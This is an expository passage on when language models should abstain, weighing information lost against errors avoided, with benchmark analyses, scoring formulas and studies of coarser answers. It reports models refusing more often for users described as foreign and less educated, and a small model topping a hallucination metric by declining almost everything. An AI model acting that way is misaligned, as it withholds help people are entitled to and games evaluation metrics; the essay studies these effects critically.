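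This is probably the best argument for abstention. It applies where errors have serious consequences and readers are unlikely to use a probability well. It is weaker where mistakes matter little, or where the asker is an engineer or a program that compares the number with a threshold. It also assumes that hedges can't be made more specific. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, observe that "probably March 10, 1879" does not show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. Yona and colleagues suggest marking the particular date or line of code that is in doubt instead of qualifying the whole reply. How readers respond to such signals, and whether they prefer systems that omit them, are empirical questions.

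Finally, some settings require a single decision and have no reader to weigh a probability. A program on a phone may have to choose between solving a problem itself and passing it to a larger model that costs more to run. The operator knows what each option costs, so a single threshold covers every case, and by the earlier argument the program needs only a good ranking around that threshold. Training a model to make just this decision can work well. Yang and colleagues compared methods on mathematical problems, scoring each by the average of its F1 scores for the two choices, solving and handing over. Their trained model scored 0.80, against 0.78 for a method that generated five full solutions and checked whether they agreed. The gain in quality is small, but the trained model decided before attempting a solution and used only about 151 tokens (word fragments).

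The saving makes the system less flexible. When the larger model becomes cheaper, the operator will want to hand over more problems to it. A model trained to output only "solve" or "hand over" would need retraining to shift its threshold, whereas if it reported a calibrated probability, the operator would only have to change one number.

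## Whether frequent "insufficient information" replies make a system uninformative

When a program on a phone declines a problem and hands it to a larger model, the user still gets an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads "insufficient information" has to find the answer some other way, and after enough of these replies may stop asking. The complaint that such a system is uninformative rests on three premises:

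1. A non-answer carries no information.
2. Non-answers fall on the hard questions.
3. The hard questions are the ones worth asking.

If all three hold, a system that often abstains is of little use, because it helps people only where they least need help.

### True but uninformative answers

A system that never answers is plainly uninformative. To test truthfulness, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. They therefore score informativeness separately, by whether an answer provides information that reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They compare the two measures loosely to precision and recall.

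The second measure changed the results a great deal. The best model was the largest version of GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, which left 37% that were true but uninformative. For a human participant with internet access, 94% of answers were true and 87% were both true and informative.

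Changing the prompt made GPT-3 much more or less truthful but hardly affected the share of answers that were both true and informative. The prompts that improved truthfulness must therefore have worked mainly by replacing false answers with true but uninformative ones. That can still be an improvement, since many of the false answers were misconceptions that people might well believe.

Lin and colleagues tested models that are long obsolete, and they scored informativeness as a yes-or-no judgement. A finer measure is needed to show how much an asker loses when a system declines to answer.

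### How much a non-answer tells the asker

A reply carries information only if the asker could not have predicted it, so a system that answers every question with "No comment" is uninformative. If a system abstains only when its confidence is low, "I don't know" carries some information, because the asker can infer that the question is hard for that system. The asker then knows to look elsewhere and has not been given a guess that could be mistaken for knowledge.

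Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If half of all questions are hard for a system and it abstains on exactly those, the asker learns one bit about each question's difficulty from whether the system answers. If it abstains on 98% of questions, the asker learns at most 0.14 bits per question, because they already expected it to abstain. If it abstains at random, they learn nothing about difficulty. The first premise is therefore false for a system that abstains selectively, but it comes closer to the truth as abstentions become more common.

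An asker who learns that a question is hard still doesn't know the answer. To measure the lost information, suppose that every question has four options and that the asker initially gives each a 25% chance. The asker's uncertainty, measured as entropy (−Σ p log₂ p), is then 2 bits. On an easy question, a calibrated system puts 95% on one option and divides the rest equally among the other three. That leaves 0.37 bits of uncertainty, so the asker gains 1.63 bits. On a hard question, the system puts 50% on one option and again divides the rest equally. That leaves 1.79 bits, so the asker gains only 0.21 bits.

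The table compares four ways of replying. In a plain answer, the system gives its best option without indicating how sure it is, so the asker can judge the answer only by the system's past accuracy. If the system answers every question this way, that accuracy is 72.5% when half the questions are hard and 54.5% when 90% are.

| How the system replies | Bits gained per question, half of them hard | Bits gained per question, nine in ten hard |
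|---|---|---|
| Probabilities on every question | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Plain answers to easy questions, silence on hard ones | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Plain answers to every question | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Plain answers, with as many silences placed at random | 0.36 | 0.03 |

When half the questions are hard, a system that declines to answer the hard ones provides about 11% less information than one that states probabilities, and when nine in ten are hard, it provides about 53% less. The loss is small in the first case because answers to the hard questions contained so little information.

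When half the questions are hard, a system that declines to answer them conveys more information than one that answers everything without indicating its confidence. The asker gets fewer answers but knows that each is 95% reliable, whereas the other system mixes good answers with weak ones and doesn't mark which is which. This advantage disappears once about 73% of the questions are hard, because the information lost by withholding so many weak answers then outweighs the benefit of knowing which answers are strong.

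Frequent abstention can make a system uninformative even if it always follows its abstention rule correctly. How much information is lost depends on how good the withheld answers are. If the system had a 25% chance of answering each hard question correctly, no better than guessing, abstaining would lose no information compared with stating probabilities, however many hard questions there were.

### Bits and usefulness

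Bits measure uncertainty, but people usually ask questions because they want to act on the answers. Murphy's distinction between a forecast's quality and its value applies here too, because the same hard answer, which provides 0.21 bits, can be very useful to one person and useless to another.

A mechanic knows that exactly one of four components is faulty and tests them one at a time until the fault turns up. With no information, this takes 2.5 tests on average. On an easy question, the system puts 95% on one component, and starting there reduces the average to 1.1 tests. On a hard question, it puts 50% on one component, and the average is 2. Answers to easy questions therefore save 1.4 tests on average, and answers to hard ones save 0.5. If half the questions are hard and the system declines to answer them, the mechanic loses about 26% of the possible saving, more than twice the percentage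 lost when measured in bits. If nine in ten are hard, the loss is about 76%.

By contrast, suppose an asker has one chance to act and should act only on an answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. An answer that is only 50% likely to be right would not change what this person does, so they lose nothing when the system declines to answer the hard questions, however many there are.

The mechanic can easily try again after a wrong answer, but the other asker cannot. Tasks differ in the same way. In *AA-Omniscience*, its 2025 announcement of a test of factual knowledge, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis argues that a system should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are still useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. That is right about code that someone will test before using. A possibly wrong answer can also be useful for some factual questions,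 if the asker can check an answer more easily than find one.

### Hard questions and questions worth asking

The second premise, that non-answers fall on the hard questions, is roughly true if "hard" means hard for the particular system. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, measured what share of withheld answers would have been wrong, across nine combinations of open models and sets of factual questions. The share averaged 59% when they chose which answers to withhold by the probability the model had given to its own words, and 85% when they sampled several answers and measured how far these disagreed in meaning. Even with the better method, about one in seven withheld answers would have been right. These losses from over-abstention come on top of those in the four-option example, where the system sorted the questions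 perfectly.

The third premise is the weakest. How hard a question is for a system depends largely on its training data or the documents supplied to it, and has little to do with how much anyone needs the answer. When the staff-handbook assistant declines the question about parental leave, the asker loses only the time it takes to contact the personnel department. But an answer that is easy for the system may be very valuable to someone who has no other way to get it. Declining does the most harm when the asker can't easily find the answer elsewhere and the system had a fair chance of being right.

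For some people, though, the premise is largely true. A student learning tax law mostly asks about things that every textbook covers. A tax lawyer already knows those things and asks about obscure provisions, which the system is least likely to answer correctly. With the same threshold for both, the system could answer half of the student's questions and a tenth of the lawyer's. In the four-option example, the student would get 0.82 bits per question and the lawyer 0.16, so it would be fair to call the system uninformative for the lawyer but not for the student.

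Published abstention rates come mostly from difficult, specialist questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *AA-Omniscience* so that only an expert in the field would know the answers, and tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were difficult enough. A model that declines a third of such questions would probably decline a far smaller share of the questions most people ask.

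### How single scores price silence

Ranking systems by a single score requires deciding how much a non-answer is worth, and most common scores do this only implicitly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 right and 800 wrong.

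| Score | Cautious model (answers 5%) | Bolder model (answers 80%) | Higher-ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% | Bolder |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% | Cautious |
| Right minus wrong, as a share of all questions | 4.9% | 64% | Bolder |
| Right answers, as a share of answered questions | 99% | 90% | Cautious |

As Zhang and colleagues point out, accuracy over all questions counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer. A hallucination rate defined as the share of all questions answered wrongly counts an abstention the same as a right answer. The net score is accuracy minus this hallucination rate, so it places an abstention midway between a right answer and a wrong one. Accuracy over only the answered questions leaves abstentions out, so it doesn't show how many questions went unanswered.

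The first three scores are all cases of the scoring rule with error penalty L. When the rule is rescaled so that a wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 1, an abstention scores L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold t. Accuracy corresponds to L = 0 and a threshold of 0, and suits someone who would act on any answer, however doubtful. The net score corresponds to L = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1 and the ranking approaches that of the hallucination rate, which suits someone who would act only on answers that are certain, though few people are at either extreme.

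Of the two imaginary models, the bolder one is more useful until L reaches about 8.4, a threshold of 89%, and the cautious one is more useful above that. This holds only if both models must be used as they are. Zhang and colleagues note that the bolder model might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only the 5% of its answers in which it was most confident. We can't tell from the scores in the table whether it would, so we can't tell which model is better at identifying which of its answers are correct. To find out, we would have to compare the models' selective risk at the same coverage.

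### The AA-Omniscience benchmark

AA-Omniscience is a useful test of these ideas because Artificial Analysis publishes three scores for each model. The original version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search tools or documents. Jackson and colleagues instruct each model to answer only if it is confident and tell it that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A second model grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is incorrect.

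Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The three scores are:

- Net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)
- Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The last formula differs from the hallucination rate that Zhang and colleagues use because it leaves correct answers out of the denominator. It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a right one. By this definition, the imaginary model that abstains less has a rate of 29% rather than 8%.

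Because the denominator includes only the questions a model did not answer correctly, its hallucination rate can rise even when it makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right and 5 wrong, and declines 45. Its hallucination rate is 5/50, or 10%. If a later version also answers 40 of the declined questions correctly, it gets 90 right and 5 wrong, and declines 5. Its rate is then 5/10, or 50%. A high rate on this benchmark therefore does not mean that a large share of the model's answers are wrong.

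Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set in the autumn of 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. It drops questions that were already public or had become so easy that they no longer separated models, and adds new ones, so its scores can't be compared directly with scores from the original set.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is second with a net score of 48, and its Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, so its share of wrong answers is 68 − 46 = 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy can be calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. If c and i are the shares of all questions it answered correctly and incorrectly, then c − i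 = 0.54 and i = 0.11 × (1 − c), so c = 0.65/1.11, or about 0.59.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

When Gemini 4 Carbon commits to an answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. But it leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer, which by the complaint's reasoning should make it the less useful of the two. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones.

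If the penalty for a wrong answer is L, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 58.6 − 4.6L and Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22L. The scores are equal when L is about 0.54, although rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.60. A penalty of 0.54 implies a threshold of about 35%. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore better for anyone who loses more than about half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, and Fable 5.1 is better for people who lose less, such as the mechanic, who can easily test a doubtful suggestion.

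This comparison uses both models' plain answers, without stated confidence. If Fable 5.1 attached good probabilities to its answers, it might match or beat Gemini 4 Carbon at the same coverage, but these scores don't show whether it would.

Ranking by hallucination rate alone puts yet another model first, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which has a rate of 4% in version 1.1 but is not among the top three on net score. With that rate and a net score of at most 46, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Its low rate therefore comes at least partly from declining questions that other leading models can answer.

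A system can make fewer errors without giving fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, on the original questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Astra declined or partly answered about half of the questions it didn't get right, whereas Sol gave wrong answers to nearly all of the ones it missed. But Astra may also know more than Sol, in which case the rise in accuracy could hide cases where Astra declined questions it could have answered correctly.

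### Scoring well by declining

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the net score. A model that declined every question would score 0, and only three of the 36 models they tested in 2025 scored higher, so it would have ranked fourth. They considered this a minor problem in practice because the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

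Within a few months, a model came close to the extreme case. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small open model from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, had a net score of −1 on the original questions, the best in its size class. Other models of similar size scored between −70 and −89. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) attributes this score to the model declining the vast majority of the questions. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B also had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%.

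These two figures also limit how accurate the model can be. It gave wrong answers to about 1% of the questions it didn't get right, and its right answers minus its wrong ones came to about −1% of all questions, so it got at most about 1% of all questions right, even allowing for rounding. This model, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, answered almost none of the questions.

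At least one user took the figure at face value, asking on the download page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* why the model was beating the leading models and calling it "almost the ideal Database/Knowledge Retrieval Engine". A reply, apparently from the developers, explained that a small model can get a low rate by frequently saying that it doesn't know. It said they had not advertised the figure because it has to be read together with the answer rate and accuracy.

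MiniCPM5-1B is close to useless as a source of expert facts because very small models know hardly any of them, not because it abstains. A model with a net score of −89 can have answered at most 5.5% of the questions correctly. It would be more useful than no answer only to someone willing to act on answers with about a 5% chance of being right. Declining to answer these questions is therefore the best that very small models can do on their own.

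The complaint fits its successor, MiniCPM5-2B, better. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of all questions right and had a net score of −12, which means it got about 20% wrong. It declined most questions and still gave more than two wrong answers for every right one. The main benefit of declining often should be that the remaining answers are trustworthy, and these were not. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model, got twice as many questions right (16%), but it also got 69% wrong, for a net score of −53. MiniCPM5-2B is the less harmful of the two if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.16 times the credit for a right one, but neither is much use for questions like these.

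Artificial Analysis leaves the net score out of its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking based on several tests. The index instead gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would get no credit for accuracy and full credit for non-hallucination, which is a third of the available credit. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would earn the same total, with half the credit for accuracy and none for non-hallucination. The two models would also tie under the net score.

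How much a model can gain in rank by declining to answer depends on how good the other models are. In 2025 the best net score was 4.8. By September 2026 the best score on the same questions was 44, so a model that never answered would have been far behind the leaders. As models learn more of the facts in a test, never answering becomes a worse strategy under the net score, though it still earns a perfect hallucination rate.

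### Who gets the non-answers

An average over all askers can hide large differences between them. If the student and the tax lawyer ask equal numbers of questions, the system answers 30% of questions overall, which matches neither person's experience. The lawyer can consult a library or a colleague. People who ask about a small country's laws, or in a language with little text online, may also have mostly hard questions, and they may have fewer other sources to consult.

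Besides covering groups unevenly, abstention can make the remaining answers less reliable for some of them. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied systems that sort images or texts into categories and decline when unsure. Across five datasets, they found that abstention could improve average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups, and that for some groups, accuracy on the answered cases fell as the system abstained more.

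Withholding the least confident answers can lower accuracy for a group when the system is confidently wrong about that group, often because it relies on a clue that holds for most people but not for them. Suppose the system gets 100 questions from such a group. It is confident about 40 of them and gets 12 right, and unsure about the other 60 and gets 30 right. If it answers everything, its accuracy is 42%. If it answers only when confident, its accuracy falls to 30%, because the answers it withholds are more often right than the ones it gives. Average accuracy across all groups could still rise, so someone who looked only at the average would think the system had become more careful.

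Jones and colleagues remedied this by training systems to have similar accuracy for every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. Their systems chose from a fixed list of categories, so the effect may differ in size for chatbots that answer open questions. But any system that uses one threshold for everybody could have the same underlying problem, a confidence score that ranks answers well for most people and badly for some.

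A system may also decline because of who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked three models the same multiple-choice questions, attaching different short biographies of the user. Claude 3 Opus declined nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a foreign user with little formal education, against 3.6% when there was no biography. Because the questions were the same, gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain the difference. Some of these replies may have been refusals on policy grounds, since certain topics were sensitive, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a user who gets such a reply can't tell from it that the system would have answered the same question for somebody else.

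## Partial answers, clarifying questions and searches in place of silence

A system that can't reliably answer a question as asked may still be able to help by giving a less specific answer, asking what the asker means, searching for more evidence, or explaining what is missing. People do all of these things. Psychologists have studied the less specific answer in detail, and their experiments show when people prefer it to "I don't know".

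### How people choose between precise and safe answers

A wide estimate is more likely to be right than a narrow one, but less useful. Few people would want a forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80%, although it is almost certain to be right. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates by preference to study how they weigh accuracy against informativeness. In three studies, the rankings fitted a model that adds the two together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Yaniv and Foster measured informativeness by the logarithm of the range's width, so widening an estimate from one year to ten loses as much informativeness as widening it from ten years to a hundred.

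*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) built on earlier experiments with general-knowledge questions. In those experiments, people who could withhold answers were right more often when they did answer, but gave fewer right answers in total. They became even more selective when the penalty for a wrong answer was ten times the reward for a right one. Their decisions to answer or withhold depended almost entirely on their confidence, much as the threshold rule requires.

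In the 2002 experiments, participants could give a coarser answer instead of withholding one. Forty students answered 40 questions about quantities, such as the year Boris Becker last won the Wimbledon men's final. They had to answer each question twice, once with a narrow range and once with a wide one (3 years and 10 years for the Becker question). They then imagined that they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give.

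The students chose the narrow answer 41% of the time. Across all questions, 32% of the narrow answers and 75% of the wide ones were right, compared with 59% of the answers the students chose. When they chose the narrow answer, it was right 50% of the time. When they chose the wide one, the narrow answer would have been right only 21% of the time, so they mostly gave up precision where the precise answer would have been wrong.

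In a later experiment by Goldsmith and colleagues, students earned 1 shekel for a correct wide answer and lost 1 for any wrong answer. A correct narrow answer earned 2 shekels on half of the questions and 5 on the rest. The students gave narrow answers to 19% of the 2-shekel questions and 29% of the 5-shekel questions. A simple rule predicted about 90% of their choices: give the narrow answer if confidence in it is above a threshold, and otherwise give the wide one. The threshold was about 74% at the lower reward and 58% at the higher one. A rule that compared the two answers' chances of being correct predicted only 76% of choices.

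The simple rule ignores part of the problem. At the higher reward, the narrow answer has the better expected payoff whenever its chance of being right is more than a third of the wide answer's. The narrow answers met that condition on average, but the students chose wide answers for 71% of those questions.

The rule also implies, oddly, that people who know very little should keep widening their answer until it is safe, and say, for example, that Disney's *Snow White* came out "sometime between 1880 and 1970". In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) tested whether people do this. They asked 24 students 40 questions, half moderately difficult and half very hard, let them answer with any range they liked, and told them to be as helpful as possible to a friend.

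The students' average confidence was 71% on the moderate questions and 60% on the hard ones, and they were right 63% and 37% of the time. If they had cared only about reaching a fixed level of confidence, they would have widened their answers to the hard questions until they were equally sure of both kinds. The same pattern appeared in another experiment, which used only very hard questions but had the students first read short texts that contained half of the answers, so the cause was how much they knew and not how the questions were written.

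Ackerman and Goldsmith conclude that people also have a minimum level of informativeness. When people have to answer and no answer meets both minimums, they often give one they don't much believe but which is precise enough to sound sensible. The last experiment also allowed "don't know". The students chose it for 45% of the hard questions and 30% of the moderate ones, although a range like "between 0 and 10 million" would have been safe.

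The participants were small groups of students at one university answering numerical questions, but the results suggest that coarser answers can't fully replace abstention. A coarse answer helps when it is both likely to be right and precise enough to be useful. "I don't know" is appropriate when no such answer exists.

### How a model can coarsen its answer

A language model can look for a suitable level of detail by comparing its own replies:

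1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness so that the replies can differ.
2. Work out every coarser answer that each reply implies. For example, "14 March 1879" implies March 1879, the year 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century.
3. Find the most specific answer that enough of the replies share.
4. Give that answer, or "I don't know" if no answer has enough support.

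The film director David Lean died on 16 April 1991, but Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 20 April 1991. The model's 20 sampled replies did not agree well enough on the day, but all of them implied April 1991, so this method would correctly give the month. With DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday, the method would produce "I don't know", because the guesses do not all fall in the same season.

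In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced GRANOLA, an evaluation method that accepts correct answers at several levels of detail. If the question is who wrote *The Golden Gate*, it accepts "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". The researchers also introduced DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation), which samples several answers from a model and then has the model write the most specific answer consistent with them.

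DRAG has to generate many replies to answer one question. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to choose the right level of detail in a single reply. They asked four open models, with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters, for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 well-known people. For each question they sampled 20 replies and took the most specific answer that at least 16 supported. They then trained the model to give that answer directly, or to reply "I don't know" if the replies contained usable answers but none had enough support.

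The 16-of-20 rule measures agreement and doesn't check whether the answer is true. Coarsening an answer therefore removes details that the model is inconsistent about, but not errors that it makes every time. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's replies put his birth in 1898, so the trained model gave that year too.

### What a coarser answer is worth

To compare a year with an exact date, Ellinger and Groh measure how far each one narrows the range of possibilities. For dates, they start from a range of 1,000 years and treat one day as the finest level. The value of a right answer is

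G = log(1,000 / width of the answer in years) / log(1,000 / width of a day in years).

A year has a width of 1 and a day has a width of 1/365, so a correct year scores log(1,000)/log(365,000), or about 0.54, and a correct day scores 1. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and no answer scores 0.

Suppose a system is certain of the year and has a probability q of being right about the day. Naming the day has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. This is higher than the score for naming the year, 0.54, only if q is above about 77%.

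The table applies the formula to a system that is less sure of finer details. The third column gives 1/(1 + G), the confidence above which an answer is better than silence.

| Level of detail | Value if right (G) | Confidence needed to beat silence | System's confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% | 40% | −0.20 |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% | 60% | 0.04 |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% | 95% | 0.46 |
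| Decade | 0.36 | 74% | 98% | 0.33 |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% | 99% | 0.17 |

This system should give the year. If it could only give an exact date or abstain, it should abstain, and the asker would not get the year, which is 95% likely to be right.

A system needs more confidence to give a coarser answer, because a right answer scores less while the penalty for a wrong one stays the same. A system that is 80% sure of the century should therefore abstain. This has much the same effect as the minimum level of informativeness that Ackerman and Goldsmith found in people.

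The 77% figure depends on the penalty and the starting range. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 points, the system would need to be 88% sure of the day. If the asker already knew the century, a right year would be worth only 0.44, and the system would need to be only 72% sure of the day. The formula also doesn't account for what the answer is for. Someone who wants to send a birthday card has no use for the year, however certain it is. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a fixed scale doesn't capture such differences.

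### Whether training improves the trade-off

On questions about dates, training raised the score of all four models. The table gives average scores multiplied by 100, and a system that never answered would score 0. For the "One fixed level" column, Ellinger and Groh took the untrained model's answers and reduced any more specific than a chosen level to that level. For each model they used the level that gave the best test score, which was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others.

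| Model | Untrained | DRAG | One fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Ministral is the clearest success, scoring almost twice as high after training as it did with every date shortened to the year. LFM2.5 improved the most, but its score only rose from far below what it would get by declining every question to just above that. For Gemma, the largest model, always giving just the year would have worked much better than training. On questions about places, training raised the scores of the three smaller models by between 17 and 44 points and lowered Gemma's by about 3.

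Much of the improvement came from avoiding errors. When Ellinger and Groh scored a wrong answer as 0, the same as silence, training lowered all four models' scores for places. Someone who loses nothing from a wrong answer would therefore have been better off with the untrained models on those questions.

Training can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. Ellinger and Groh compared each model's answers before and after training, using kinds of question that the training did not include, such as who owns a company. Gemma's answer from before training was better in 1,103 of these comparisons, and in 916 of those, training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 16-of-20 rule may have taught the model to answer even when some of its replies disagreed.

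The same comparisons illustrate the opposite danger. Any right answer beat an abstention, any abstention beat a wrong answer, and detail counted only when both answers were right. Under those rules, a generic reply such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or untrained. Counting coarse answers as correct is therefore not enough, because a system can then do well with replies that tell the asker nothing.

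### Making long texts less specific

Abstention works poorly for long answers. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a system with low confidence in one date shouldn't have to withhold the whole text. In 2023, an answer from Google's chatbot Bard included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Removing "very first" would have made the claim true.

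*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes a method called Selective Abstraction. The model first writes its answer, splits it into claims that each contain one piece of information, and states its confidence in each claim. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and states its confidence in those too. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the remaining claims into a readable text.

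To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many things of the same type fit each claim. If N is the number of people in a database and n is the number who fit the claim, its information is

I = 1 − log(n)/log(N).

Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of about 0.39, and "born in England" about 0.28. Changing London to England keeps roughly 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none. Coverage here is the share of the original text's information that is kept, and risk is the share of claims for which a checking program finds no support in Wikipedia.

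Selective Abstraction was tested on five models, using 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. The measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, where a smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, Selective Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 35.61%, with GPT-5.2 on the biographies.

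The advantage was smaller, averaging 7% and 8%, over a method that only asked the model to revise each doubtful claim. Most of the benefit may therefore come from letting the model be vaguer, and less from the ordered series of versions. The coverage measure also has a weakness, because it credits a false claim with as much information as a true one of the same specificity. But human and AI judges generally preferred the less specific texts to the originals, which suggests the gain in reliability didn't make them less useful overall.

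### When the evidence itself is too coarse

In Selective Abstraction, the model chooses to be less specific. Sometimes, though, the documents given to a system support only a less specific answer than the question asks for. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studies what models do in this situation. For example, someone asks which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the page supplied to the model mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family of diseases.

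The study compared pages that mention the exact disease, only its family, or neither. Each question offered five possible diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The main results are averages for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

A page that mentioned neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points compared with having no page. A page that mentioned only the family raised it by 14.7 points. The 13.8-point difference consisted of 7.7 points more wrong answers and 6.1 points more right ones. When the models answered from a family-only page, they were right between 45% and 59% of the time, compared with 84% to 95% when the page mentioned the exact disease.

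With these figures, the extra answers are worth having only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one, which is unlikely in medicine. Rayeed and colleagues repeated the test with questions about which species eat, attack or pollinate which others. Abstention was 14.3 points lower with the coarse pages, and most of the extra answers were wrong.

The effect varied widely across the three models: 22.1 points for OLMo 2, 18.2 for Granite and only 1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. A second test gives stronger evidence that coarse information discourages abstention. Rayeed and colleagues took pages that mentioned the exact disease and either replaced the disease's name with its family's name or deleted the sentence that named it. All three models abstained less when given the family name than when the sentence was deleted, by an average of 17.4 points.

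Obvious remedies did not work well. A 14-billion-parameter model was no more accurate on the coarse pages than the 7-billion-parameter one. An instruction to abstain when the page mentioned only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that contained the answer.

The multiple-choice test did not offer a coarse answer, so these results don't show that coarse answers are a bad idea. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, between 17.5% and 45% of the models' answers to questions with family-only pages gave just the family, and no model gave the exact disease. The danger is greatest when a system must choose between a specific answer and none, as in many tests and computer programs.

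A system can also look up the members of a disease family. Given the right family, a medical database returned a median of 14 diseases, and the list contained the expected answer 98.5% of the time. But a page about a drug often mentions several families of disease, including those related to side effects and other uses. When a model had to pick the family from the page, the list contained the answer only 30% of the time, and the whole process found a correct disease in 26.8% of cases. Rayeed and colleagues suggest giving the asker the list when no candidate clearly leads. A doctor might find a short list useful, although the grading rules of SimpleQA Verified would count it as "not attempted".

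### Asking what the question means

More evidence won't help if the question has several meanings. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two good answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. Suppose 60% of askers mean the country, and a right answer scores 1 while a wrong one scores −1. Replying "Tbilisi" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the system asks which Georgia the person means, it can expect to score 1, minus a penalty for the inconvenience of the extra exchange. It could also score 1 without the delay by giving both answers and saying which place each one refers to.

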